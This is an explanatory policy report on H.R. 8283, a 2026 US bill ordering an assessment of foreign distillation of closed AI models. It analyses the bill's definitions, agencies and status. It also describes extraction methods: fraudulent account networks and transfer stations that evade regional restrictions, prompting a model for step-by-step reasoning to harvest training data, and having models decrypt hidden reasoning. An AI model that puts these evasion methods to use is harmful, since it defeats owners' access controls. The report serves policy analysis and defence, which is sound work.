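# Assessing foreign theft of AI model capabilities: what a United States interagency review would have to establish

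## What the review is and what it is asked to find

American AI companies and United States agencies say that developers abroad, most of them in China, train their own AI models on answers collected from American models, using accounts that hide who is asking. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), is a bill that would order several departments to assess who does this, from where, by what methods and with what state help. As of early December 2026, the bill is not law and no other statute orders the assessment. Anyone who proposes to penalise a foreign developer for copying a model still needs answers to most of the bill's questions.

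### Distillation and access

The technique at issue is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at everyday arithmetic. She asks a stronger model, called the teacher, what a customer pays for an $80 coat after a 25 per cent discount and 10 per cent tax. The teacher's output shows that the discount is $20, which leaves $60, and that the tax adds $6, for a total of $66. The developer saves the question and answer as a pair, does the same with tens of thousands of other questions, and trains the smaller model, called the student, on these pairs.

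A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training on the saved pairs means adjusting the student's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until it gives high probability to the tokens that the teacher wrote. For a question $x$ and a teacher's reply made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the developer tries to make this quantity small across all the pairs:

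$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities the student assigns. The formula does not include the teacher's weights, which stay on the owner's machines. The student acquires some of the teacher's behaviour.

In the coat example, the working is more useful to the student than the answer of $66 alone, because the working shows the method. Many recent models write out long working like this, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some model owners hide it or show customers only a summary, partly to keep competitors from training on it.

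Distillation is not improper in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, AI companies tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, but using it to replicate a leading model without permission breaks their terms of use. Popular accounts sometimes include the misconduct in the definition. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) describes distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which would make all in-house distillation fraudulent. The bill avoids this mistake by describing authorised training as a legitimate research method in its opening section.

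The teacher models in this dispute are closed-source. Their owners keep the weights private and give customers access only through interfaces they control, such as a chat window or an application programming interface (API). Through an API, a customer's software can send thousands of prompts at a time and receive the answers automatically. Either way, the customer usually needs an account, and an API account has a payment method and is billed by the token. Customers also accept terms of service, which commonly forbid using the answers to build a competing model. Some owners also restrict access by region. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, do not offer their models to customers in China, so a developer in Beijing who wants Claude's answers has to borrow or buy an account that appears to belong somewhere else, or create one under false details.

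### From company complaints to a bill

The subject moved from company blogs to federal policy within a few months. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic reported some 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that OpenAI made its own accusations against the Chinese developer DeepSeek before a House committee. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information with one another to detect extraction.

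Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April. His co-sponsor was John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China. The Straits Times called the proposal the first significant step by Congress on the subject. The select committee was preparing its own report at the time, which singled out the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

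The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy followed on 23 April with memorandum NSTM-4. A day later, Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had promised action against foreign technology companies and had singled out China. According to Huxiu, the memorandum classes foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. This position commits the administration to treating the practice as serious, but it leaves open most of what section 4 of H.R. 8283 would require a department to determine, such as how many campaigns there have been and how much each yielded.

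On 8 September the FBI also issued a joint public advisory with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency, CISA (short for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). It warned of distillation by China-based AI companies, whose tactics the three agencies called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

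### The eight matters in section 4

Section 4 of the bill contains the assessment. Its central term is "model extraction attack", roughly the unauthorised querying of a closed-source model in order to build or improve another one. The assessment has to include eight matters:

1. Which entities of concern have carried out model extraction attacks, in the past or at present, and which are fraudulent account network providers, meaning foreign suppliers of accounts that get round an owner's location restrictions.
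2. Which countries the attacks have come from, and where the account providers are.
3. Which government agencies in countries of concern have given material assistance to the entities named under matter 1.
4. What methods those entities use, including the part that account providers play, the location of the providers' offices and data centres, and the number of attacks attempted over two calendar years.
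5. What the strengths and weaknesses are of the various ways of detecting an attack.
6. What successful attacks over the same two years have meant for the American economy and for national security.
7. How the government is helping model owners to detect attacks, deter them and punish the attackers.
8. A diplomatic strategy for enlisting allies and partners in detection and prevention.

Matters 1 to 6 require facts, such as whether a firm ran the accounts, or at least judgements that later evidence could show to be wrong. Nobody will measure the consequences in matter 6 exactly, but they have a true size, so an estimate of them can be wrong. Matters 7 and 8 require plans. Evidence cannot refute a diplomatic strategy, though a strategy based on a mistaken answer to matter 2 would send American diplomats to the wrong countries. Matter 7 does not quite fit this division, because it is worded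 in the present tense (how the government "is assisting" owners) and a department could satisfy it by listing existing programmes, however limited.

The answers depend on one another more than the order of the list suggests. The review cannot begin matter 3 until it has names from matter 1. Matter 6 covers only attacks that succeeded, so it requires a finding that a student model improved by training on stolen answers. Matter 5 logically belongs first, because the value of a name found under matter 1 depends on how often the method used to find it identifies the wrong party.

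The phrase "to the extent possible" qualifies the requirements to locate the providers' premises and count attempted attacks. It does not qualify the requirement to name companies and the government bodies behind them, although attribution is usually harder than counting. The main questions do include the words "which, if any", so an honest assessment could produce a short list or an empty one. Section 4 sets no standard of proof for any of these findings.

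The two-year window covers "the previous two calendar years" from the date the responsible secretary begins work. If calendar years run from January to December, as they normally do, an assessment begun in December 2026 would count attacks from 2024 and 2025 but omit everything attempted in 2026, the year the issue became a federal concern. An assessment begun a month later would cover 2025 and 2026 instead. Reading the phrase more loosely, as the 24 months before the start date, would avoid this problem. It is unclear from the text which reading applies. The naming of entities under matter 1 has no such window and can go back as far as the evidence does.

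The assessment is due 180 days after enactment and the report to Congress 210 days after it. If the president had signed the bill on 20 December 2026, for example, the department in charge would have had to finish the assessment by 18 June 2027, and the report would have had to reach Congress by 18 July. The report goes to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. For three years afterwards, Commerce would send an annual update with any further entities it had identified. Commerce would also have to keep checking for new attacks, new account providers and material changes in the other matters, and the bill sets no end date for that duty.

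The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. This allows an agency to state its conclusions in the open part and keep the supporting intercepts, informants and account records in the annex, where outside analysts cannot check them. The unclassified part will not necessarily be published. The bill orders two things to go on public websites: a list of attackers, and a guide to detecting and preventing attacks, due within the same 210 days. In both cases the government needs a model owner's express permission before it discloses confidential information the owner has supplied.

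Much of the evidence would come from those owners. Commerce must consult targeted companies, other firms, academic experts and industry bodies, and set up a confidential channel for reporting attacks. Owners participate voluntarily, and section 4 gives no department the power to demand records from them, cloud hosts or resellers. An owner could therefore disclose less if it had an embarrassing gap in its monitoring or large customers it would rather not discuss.

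### Countries and entities of concern

The scope of the assessment depends partly on what counts as a "country of concern". The term covers China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, and any other country that the responsible secretary designates through the assessment itself, with notice in the Federal Register. The secretary can designate only countries in Country Group D:5, the export regulations' list of countries under an American arms embargo, as published on 1 January 2026. Because designation happens through the assessment, only China and Russia would be countries of concern when work began. Iran and North Korea are both in D:5 but would still have to be designated.

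An "entity of concern" is any foreign person or entity that meets one of three tests:

- it is in a country of concern, has its headquarters there, or has an ultimate parent company with headquarters there;
- it operates under the direction or control of an entity in such a country;
- it is carrying out or attempting a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed-source model, wherever it may be.

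Every company in Shanghai meets the first test, including those that have never sent a prompt to an American model, so the label "entity of concern" does not by itself imply wrongdoing. Under the third test, conduct alone is enough. A laboratory in Paris or Dubai would become an entity of concern if it used false accounts to train on Claude's answers.

These definitions leave some odd gaps. For example, a Singaporean-owned reseller in Singapore might sell accounts to Chinese developers but do no training and extract nothing for itself. It would fit the bill's description of a fraudulent account network provider, which covers any foreign entity that knowingly supplies such accounts, but it may well fail all three tests for an entity of concern. Matter 1 covers only account providers that are entities of concern, so the review could leave the firm unnamed. It would still have to list Singapore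 under matter 2, which covers where account providers exist.

Matter 3, on state help, is similarly limited to the governments of countries of concern, so assistance from the government of the United Arab Emirates, for example, would fall outside it even if an Emirati firm were on the list. The bill also leaves some doubt about American subsidiaries, such as a Delaware company with a parent in Hangzhou, because it defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a "United States person" without defining that phrase. Definitions differ elsewhere in Congress, where an October 2026 bill described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* explicitly names Iran, North Korea and Cuba alongside China and Russia.

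### State or Commerce in charge

In the April text, the Secretary of State conducts the assessment "in coordination with" every agency on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which settles disputes between departments over export licences. Under Executive Order 12981, signed in 1995, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, and State, Defense and Energy also have votes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency take part without voting. H.R. 8283 uses the committee only to identify which agencies the Secretary must coordinate with, and gives none of them a vote on the findings.

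The list looks incomplete when compared with the September advisory. The NSA can take part through the Defense Department, but CISA belongs to Homeland Security and the FBI to Justice, and neither department sits on the committee. The bill does not stop the lead department from consulting CISA and the FBI, but two of the three agencies that have signed public findings on distillation would have no guaranteed role in the review.

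The April text also divides the work unusually between State and Commerce. State makes the assessment, designates further countries of concern and keeps the public list of attackers. Commerce consults the companies, reports to Congress, runs the channel for industry reports and does the later monitoring. In June Huizenga proposed a second version as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It gives State's three tasks to Commerce but otherwise leaves the eight matters, the deadlines and the definitions unchanged. The two versions have circulated at the same time. When the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill on 30 June, it still described the Secretary of State as making the assessment and keeping the list.

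The change would matter most for how the evidence is handled. Under the April text, Commerce would receive company records, State would assess them, and Commerce would report on the assessment within 30 days of its completion. Under the June text, Commerce would receive the records, assess them and write the report. Commerce also runs the Entity List, the export blacklist to which the named firms might be added, so the same officials would gather the facts and then have a large say in the penalty. State's strengths include its embassies, its own intelligence bureau and long experience in deciding when to accuse a foreign government publicly. Matters 3 and 8, on state help and on allies, are closer to State's ordinary work than to Commerce's, but under the June text State would contribute to them as one of several coordinating agencies.

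Commerce's standing with Congress has suffered since June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that month for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company before the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. The case is weak evidence of how well the department can trace model extraction, but members of Congress who distrust its handling of chip exports to China may hesitate to give it sole charge of dealing with model extraction.

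### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended H.R. 8283 in April and voted 43–0 to send it to the full House. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*, a page that tracks the bill, shows no passage by either chamber. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but it probably confused the committee vote with a House vote, since Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass the act in mid-November.

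Supporters of H.R. 8283 had meanwhile tried to get it passed faster by attaching it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. In mid-June FDD Action (2026) pressed for the defence bill to include a group of technology bills aimed at China, H.R. 8283 among them, and Huizenga's amendment is dated 16 June. The House Rules Committee then decided which amendments members could offer on the floor. The list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows only one amendment from Huizenga, No. 166, which deals with missile technology for Australia and the United Kingdom. The model-theft text does not appear. The list skips number 43, which leaves slight doubt, but the House almost certainly never voted on the model-theft amendment. It passed its defence bill on 22 July, largely along party lines (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*).

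H.R. 8283 is not in the House version, but it could still be added to the final text. Leaders of the two chambers negotiate that text and can include measures that neither chamber voted on in its own version. Eastland reported in the first days of December that they had agreed to add three such bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The final text had not yet come out, and people close to the talks expected it within days. Neither her report nor the roundup by Lau and colleagues, which adds a fourth bill to those under revision, mentions H.R. 8283. Both accounts are about chips, however, so the omission is weaker evidence that the bill has been left out.

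Other signs count against inclusion. FDD Action's June list gives a Senate counterpart for each of the three chip bills that have since won approval, but none for H.R. 8283. The chip bills needed the consent of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. H.R. 8283 would presumably need it too, since his committee is one of the two that would receive the report. The final defence bill will most likely not include the assessment, though only the published text can confirm this.

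If it does not, little time remains before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every bill that has not become law lapses. Somebody would then have to reintroduce the measure under a new number and take it through committee again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats by the count in Lau and colleagues, so Huizenga and Moolenaar would be in the minority. The unanimous committee vote suggests that the measure has support in both parties. A new sponsor could rewrite the eight matters or choose a different lead department.

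The AI Cyber Defense Act, the bill that MeriTalk describes, would lapse on the same day. Even if enacted, it would not be a substitute, because it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, but not to identify the attackers.

The administration could carry out the whole review on its own authority, and NSTM-4 states a reason for doing so. But a White House memorandum cannot create the statutory duty that section 4 would. As of early December 2026, H.R. 8283 does not require any secretary to name anyone, and its 180-day period has not begun.

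## What counts as an extraction attack, and how to count them

Whoever carries out the assessment has to settle what conduct to look for before naming anybody. H.R. 8283 defines a model extraction attack as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

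- get round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- rely on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of use that specifically forbid customers to build or improve another AI model with the outputs.

A laboratory in Beijing that opens accounts under false American addresses and trains on Claude's answers probably does all three. Doing only the last is enough, as when a laboratory in Dubai signs up under its own name, pays its own bills and trains a competing model on the answers.

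The definition sets no minimum size for an attack, so a hundred queries can qualify. It also applies regardless of the attacker's nationality, so a start-up in Austin that broke the same terms would fit it, although only foreign entities are subject to naming and penalties. The owner of the queried model must be a United States person, so copying a French company's closed model would not count.

Both versions of the bill use this definition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the move from State to Commerce on 22 April, before the June text, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

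### Inferring the purpose

Developers rarely announce why they are sending queries, so the bill lets assessors infer the purpose from "the totality of circumstances". It lists four, without ruling out others:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries;
- their concentration on particular capabilities;
- the coordinated use of several accounts;
- a correlation between the queries and the development timeline of another AI model.

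The list closely resembles the evidence in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which came out two months before the bill. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Those it linked to MiniMax concentrated on tool use and agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps. The timing of their queries matched MiniMax's public product roadmap.

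Ordinary customers can show the same signs. A software firm with 2,000 programmers also sends many requests, nearly all about code, from many accounts that one department manages. The timeline test is weaker still, because AI developers release models every few months and a burst of queries will usually come shortly before somebody's release. An assessor would want at least one sign that a normal customer has little reason to produce. For example, Anthropic says the DeepSeek accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there. This produces chain-of-thought training data and is of little use to anyone who only wanted the answer.

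The bill excludes model training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. IAPS notes that some AI companies sell distillation as a service to customers who want their own tuned model, and the exclusion covers those customers. An owner could also license one foreign laboratory and refuse another, in which case only the second would commit an attack if both sent the same queries.

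### Testing the definition on cases

**Heavy use of a coding assistant** is not an extraction attack. A logistics company whose programmers use an American assistant all day is building logistics software, however many requests they send. If the company is in Shenzhen and buys access from a foreign reseller, it violates the owner's regional restrictions but does not commit an extraction attack. The reseller may still be a fraudulent account network provider, because that term depends on who the customer is, not on what the customer does with the answers. The review could therefore correctly identify a reseller as such a provider without finding that any extraction had occurred.

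**Daily use by engineers at a rival laboratory** may not count as extraction. Suppose engineers at a Chinese AI developer use Claude, through borrowed accounts, to fix bugs in the program that trains their own model. They have got round a geographic restriction, and they are using Claude to "develop" or "improve" another model in the everyday sense of those words. It is less clear that they are extracting Claude's capabilities, since they take away a corrected program. Extraction is better read as collecting outputs from which another model will learn, but this is not stated in the bill. If the laboratory later trained on saved sessions, the case against it would be much stronger, although the queries would be identical. Some Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to one person cited in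 The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper probably counts as an extraction attack. Reuters reports that in November 2024 researchers there described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers published their purpose. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, subject to exceptions, and Qwen models compete with OpenAI's. The researchers could reply that a university experiment is not a competing product, or that an exception covered them. Reuters does not report how they gained access to o1. Using an account from Shanghai would probably have breached the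 regional restriction as well, but a collaborator abroad or an authorised cloud provider might have supplied the answers legitimately.

The bill has no exemption for published academic work, so this project would fall into the same legal category as a campaign of 13 million exchanges. The 2024 paper would be too old for the public list of attackers, which covers only those who have conducted or directed an attack "in the past year", but the determination for Congress has no such limit. An April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers, also in the Reuters review, is a stronger case. The researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages, then used it to train smaller models in Alibaba's own Qwen family.

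**Buying other people's recorded conversations** probably falls outside the definition as written, though this is uncertain. Some intermediaries record their customers' exchanges with an American model and sell the records. The customers send the queries to get help with their work, and the developer who buys the records as training data sends none. All three routes in the definition refer to "such querying", so an assessor would struggle to find one party that queried the model in order to train another model. If the developer had ordered the queries in advance, it would have directed the extraction, and there would be little doubt that the practice counted.

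OpenAI's definition gives a different result. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to help build another. The definition depends on use, so it would cover the buyer, but the word "systematic" might exclude a small academic project. A company and a department could therefore agree on every fact and still classify both cases differently.

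**Distilling an open-weight model**, one whose weights anyone can download, does not count as an extraction attack, even if the developer breaks the licence. This holds even when the open-weight model was itself distilled from a closed one, because the developer copying the open-weight model has never queried a closed model. The developer who made the open-weight model may be an attacker. IAPS warns that illicitly obtained capabilities spread in this way through the Chinese and the wider open-source community.

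**Theft of weights by intrusion** is also outside the definition, though the drafting leaves some doubt. An intruder who copies the weight files from a company's servers sends the model no queries. Yet the bill's opening statement of principles lists model weights and architectures among the things that foreign entities acquire "through model extraction attacks". The Congressional Budget Office reads the bill similarly in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), describing the conduct as illicit access to a model's "technical characteristics". But a statement of principles does not override a definition. Separating the two is also useful in practice, because a thief who has the weights can run the model immediately, while a developer who has only its answers still has to train a model.

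Whether getting round a technical control counts as an extraction attack depends on its purpose. In early July 2026, independent security researchers took the encrypted reasoning of frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave it to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the researchers told the companies, which fixed the vulnerability. That month, operators in the campaign OpenAI describes copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. Both groups used much the same method, but the researchers are outside the definition because they were not building a model.

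Benchmarking, or running a standard set of test questions on several models to compare them, also falls outside the definition when a university does it to publish a ranking. But a laboratory that does it to find where its own model lags is arguably using the American model to "improve" another. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, has warned that a careless anti-distillation law could make standard academic benchmarking a crime. H.R. 8283 creates no such crime, but a foreign laboratory could not be sure from the text that the bill does not cover its benchmarking.

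### The objection to relying on terms of service

The third route has drawn the sharpest criticism, from a supporter of the bill. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, argues that terms of service are private contracts that vary by provider, change often, and commonly forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. A developer could be classed as an attacker without changing its conduct, because a provider had changed its terms. She wants Congress to define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities, and to add protections for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.

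Part of the objection overstates what the bill does. A breach of terms counts only if the term specifically forbids using outputs to build or improve another model, so breaking a rule against generating political adverts, for example, would not count. Her alternative also depends on private rules more than it seems to. In this dispute, an account is usually fraudulent because its holder lied about a location or an employer, and the lie matters because the model's owner has chosen not to sell to people in that place or at that firm.

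The best reply is that if fraud were required, the laboratory in Dubai could collect ten million answers under its own name, ignore the owner's terms and still fall outside the law. FDD Action says the bill closes a loophole that lets China get around controls on AI chips by copying American models instead of training its own. On that view, the student model gains just as much from answers bought honestly as from answers obtained by fraud. Defenders can add that the penalties are discretionary, since a committee votes on export restrictions and the president "may" impose sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities.

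That last point is weaker than the others. The budget estimate covers how many will face penalties, and is little guide to how many have done something that fits the definition. If Reuters could find several candidates in published papers, the number who fit the definition is probably much larger than the number who will be penalized. Officials would then be choosing whom to penalize, and a foreign university could not count on being left alone.

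The wide definition does little harm while the government is only gathering facts, provided that each finding records which route it rests on and which version of the terms was in force at the time. It is a poor basis for sanctions when a finding rests only on breach of terms. Congress could require systematic extraction in every sanctions case, together with either account fraud or a breach that continued after the owner had told the customer to stop. This test would cover the Dubai laboratory once it had ignored a warning, but would probably not cover researchers who wrote a single paper.

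### The definition that NIST would write

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry draft guidance on distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would have to distinguish these attacks from the sharing among open-weight and open-source developers that has also driven progress in the field. Harrigan told Johnson he worries that rivals will stay six to twelve months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. That concern would suggest a definition focused on large-scale copying of leading models rather than small experiments.

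A technical agency could handle doubtful cases more carefully than a statute could, and could revise its answer as methods change. But the timetable is loose. NIST would have to begin talks with companies within 180 days of enactment and publish its standards within a year of establishing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no separate deadline for developing them. If both bills became law on the same day, the H.R. 8283 assessment would be due by NIST's deadline for starting those talks.

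The choice of participants could also bias the result. Firms with headquarters or parent companies in the listed countries could not take part, which is understandable in a security bill. (Johnson leaves Cuba off the list.) The companies that own closed models would take part, and they gain from a broad definition. Developers of open models and businesses that only use AI would also be eligible, and NIST would need to record their objections for the definition to have much influence abroad.

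### What one attack is

Counting attacks requires a unit as well as a definition. Section 4 requires the number of attempted attacks over two calendar years but does not specify whether one attack is a single query, an account, a campaign or everything a company did. Any number the department in charge gives is meaningless unless it first fixes the unit.

The companies' disclosures show how much the answers can differ. In February, Anthropic described three campaigns by three laboratories. On 30 September, OpenAI described one campaign from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the figures for that campaign.

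| Unit | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, campaign of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | over 16 million exchanges | 16,000 on the two peak days |
| Account | about 24,000 | over 4,000 users on those days |
| Account cluster | no total; one proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts | a cluster of over 15,000 users |
| Campaign | 3 | 1 |
| Company | 3 | 1 linked to the core activity; others possible |

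A report based on Anthropic's disclosure could truthfully give the number of attempted attacks as 16 million, counting requests, or as three, counting campaigns. The unit also affects the comparison with OpenAI. The campaign against OpenAI was a thousandth the size of what Anthropic reported if measured by requests, about a sixth by accounts active on the peak days, and a third by number of campaigns.

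Requests vary in size, so counting them is less objective than it looks. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, a ratio of about 87 to 1. But MiniMax targeted agentic coding, where the software calls the model again after each step, and Anthropic does not define an "exchange". If a coding task took 40 exchanges and a DeepSeek reasoning question took one, MiniMax would have collected about 325,000 worked examples against DeepSeek's 150,000, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. Counting tokens would account for the length of the answers. MeriTalk reports that the September 2026 advisory refers to billions of tokens across millions of interactions by six Chinese companies since at least late 2024, but those figures are too round to compare with anything.

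The number of accounts mostly reflects how attackers arranged their access, since one engineer can run hundreds of accounts and hundreds of strangers can share one. Anthropic found a network of 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so treating every account in it as an attack would overstate the total. Counting requests could also overstate it. According to a later Anthropic report cited by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Whether all of those requests count as extraction depends on what Moonshot did with the answers.

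A campaign comes closest to what people usually mean by an attack, and companies already use the term "campaign". Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. But it is hard to decide where one campaign ends and the next begins. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The bill's wording doesn't settle whether this was one attack or two. Its definition refers to "a" closed-source model, which might suggest one attack on each version of Claude, but the singular normally includes the plural in federal statutes.

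Counting by company would avoid these boundary disputes and show Congress how many firms are involved. But a firm that stopped in 2024 would count as one attack, and so would a firm that has attacked three American owners every month since then. The total would also leave out activity that nobody has attributed.

The report should therefore use the campaign as its main unit and publish a definition of it. A workable definition is querying of one owner's models, by one operator or several acting together, to train other models, with no break longer than 60 days. Switching to a newer version of Claude would not start a new campaign. Querying Claude and GPT at the same time would count as two, because each owner has its own records and terms. The 60-day limit is arbitrary, so the department could repeat the count with limits of 30 and 90 days. If the total changed much, readers would know not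 to rely on it.

Each campaign would then need its own entry, with the requests, accounts and dates, the route under the bill, and the company blamed, if any. For Anthropic's February disclosure the entry might read:

> Three campaigns against one owner involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. The owner reports false accounts and breaches of its regional restrictions and terms, and attributes the campaigns to three companies. The dates have not been published, and the effect on the student models has not been established.

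Because the dates are missing, the department cannot tell which of the three campaigns fall within its two calendar years and would have to ask Anthropic. A campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 should count once in the total, with its requests divided between the years.

The report also has to define "attempted" at the level it has chosen. A request succeeds if the model returns what the sender wanted. OpenAI said that the July requests were attempts and "not necessarily successful". For the purposes of the bill's question about economic and security consequences, a campaign succeeds only if it improved another model. A report that counted attempts by the request and successes by the campaign could show three successes in 16 million attempts, which would mislead careless readers into thinking that American defences were nearly perfect.

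## How account networks and other intermediaries work

A large gray market supplies accounts to people in China whom model owners bar from using their models. Laboratories collecting training data are only some of its customers.

### One request from Chengdu and back

A programmer in China who wants to use Claude can open an account with a transfer station, a gray-market proxy that forwards requests to American models from a server abroad. She can pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, according to Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who described the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

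Her coding tool sends the request to the station's server, along with some of the payroll program's files. Encryption protects the request on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before passing it on over a second encrypted connection. As *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains, the operator can therefore read and change it. The server checks the programmer's balance and removes the key, a kind of password, that identifies her as its customer. It then attaches a key from one of a pool of accounts that Anthropic has accepted and forwards the request.

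Other businesses supply that pool. Qian describes merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and dealers in payment cards. Some agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Most of these businesses handle only one or two steps in the chain. The station pays its suppliers from customer payments.

Anthropic receives a request from an accepted account at a foreign address. Claude writes the answer, and Anthropic either bills the account by the token or counts the request against a monthly subscription. The station receives the answer, deducts its own charge from the programmer's balance, and sends her the text. The station's operator can keep a copy of the whole exchange, including her employer's files.

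Sometimes another seller operates between the station and the programmer. Qian found resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A programmer who buys this way pays the Taobao seller, and the station may know nothing about her.

Qian puts the usual price at 1 yuan, or about 14 cents at seven yuan to the dollar, for usage that Anthropic sells for $1. A station can charge so little because it rarely pays full price. Its suppliers collect free credits for new accounts, buy other customers' unused quota, and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Some pay with stolen cards, which makes the access almost free to the station, though Qian could not establish how common this is.

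### The pathways in the September advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes several ways to gain access to a model besides the transfer station. The simplest is direct API access, where the developer has an account with the model owner under false details or in the name of someone abroad. A developer can also use a cloud host outside China. Amazon and Google, for example, offer Claude to their cloud customers, who contract with and pay the host.

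An aggregator gives its customers one account and one bill for models from many owners. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month, according to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Qian distinguishes aggregators from transfer stations because aggregators work under open agreements and charge standard rates. The advisory is more critical and describes aggregators as hiding users' metadata "to avoid detection".

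Many aggregators make their customers look like a single customer to the model owner without intending to deceive it. Sun and colleagues examined five open-source programs for running this kind of service, and by default none of them gave each customer a separate credential with the model owner. Anthropic also limits a business to 100 workspaces, the separate compartments within its account, so an aggregator with thousands of customers has to put many of them in the same workspace.

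Pooled subscriptions exploit the difference between the fixed monthly price the owner charges for a premium subscription and the price it charges API customers for every token. Qian gives the example of Anthropic's $200 Max plan, which sellers divide among several users with an hourly quota for each. If the plan allowed use worth $2,000 at API prices, ten people sharing it equally would each pay $20 for $200 worth of answers. According to the advisory, Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, which makes collecting answers cheaper.

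The advisory also reports that traffic switches automatically to another pathway when the model owner blocks the first. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes central systems that divide traffic among APIs, cloud hosts, aggregators and other services based on which are available and have quota left. Operators also remove identifying details from the requests.

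Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 questions to send and its cloud host closes the account after 30,000. Its system sends the next questions through a transfer station, then switches to pooled subscriptions after another ban. The laboratory's engineers may notice only a short delay. The host, the station and the model owner each hold records of part of the job, so an assessor who treated each pathway separately would count three campaigns instead of one.

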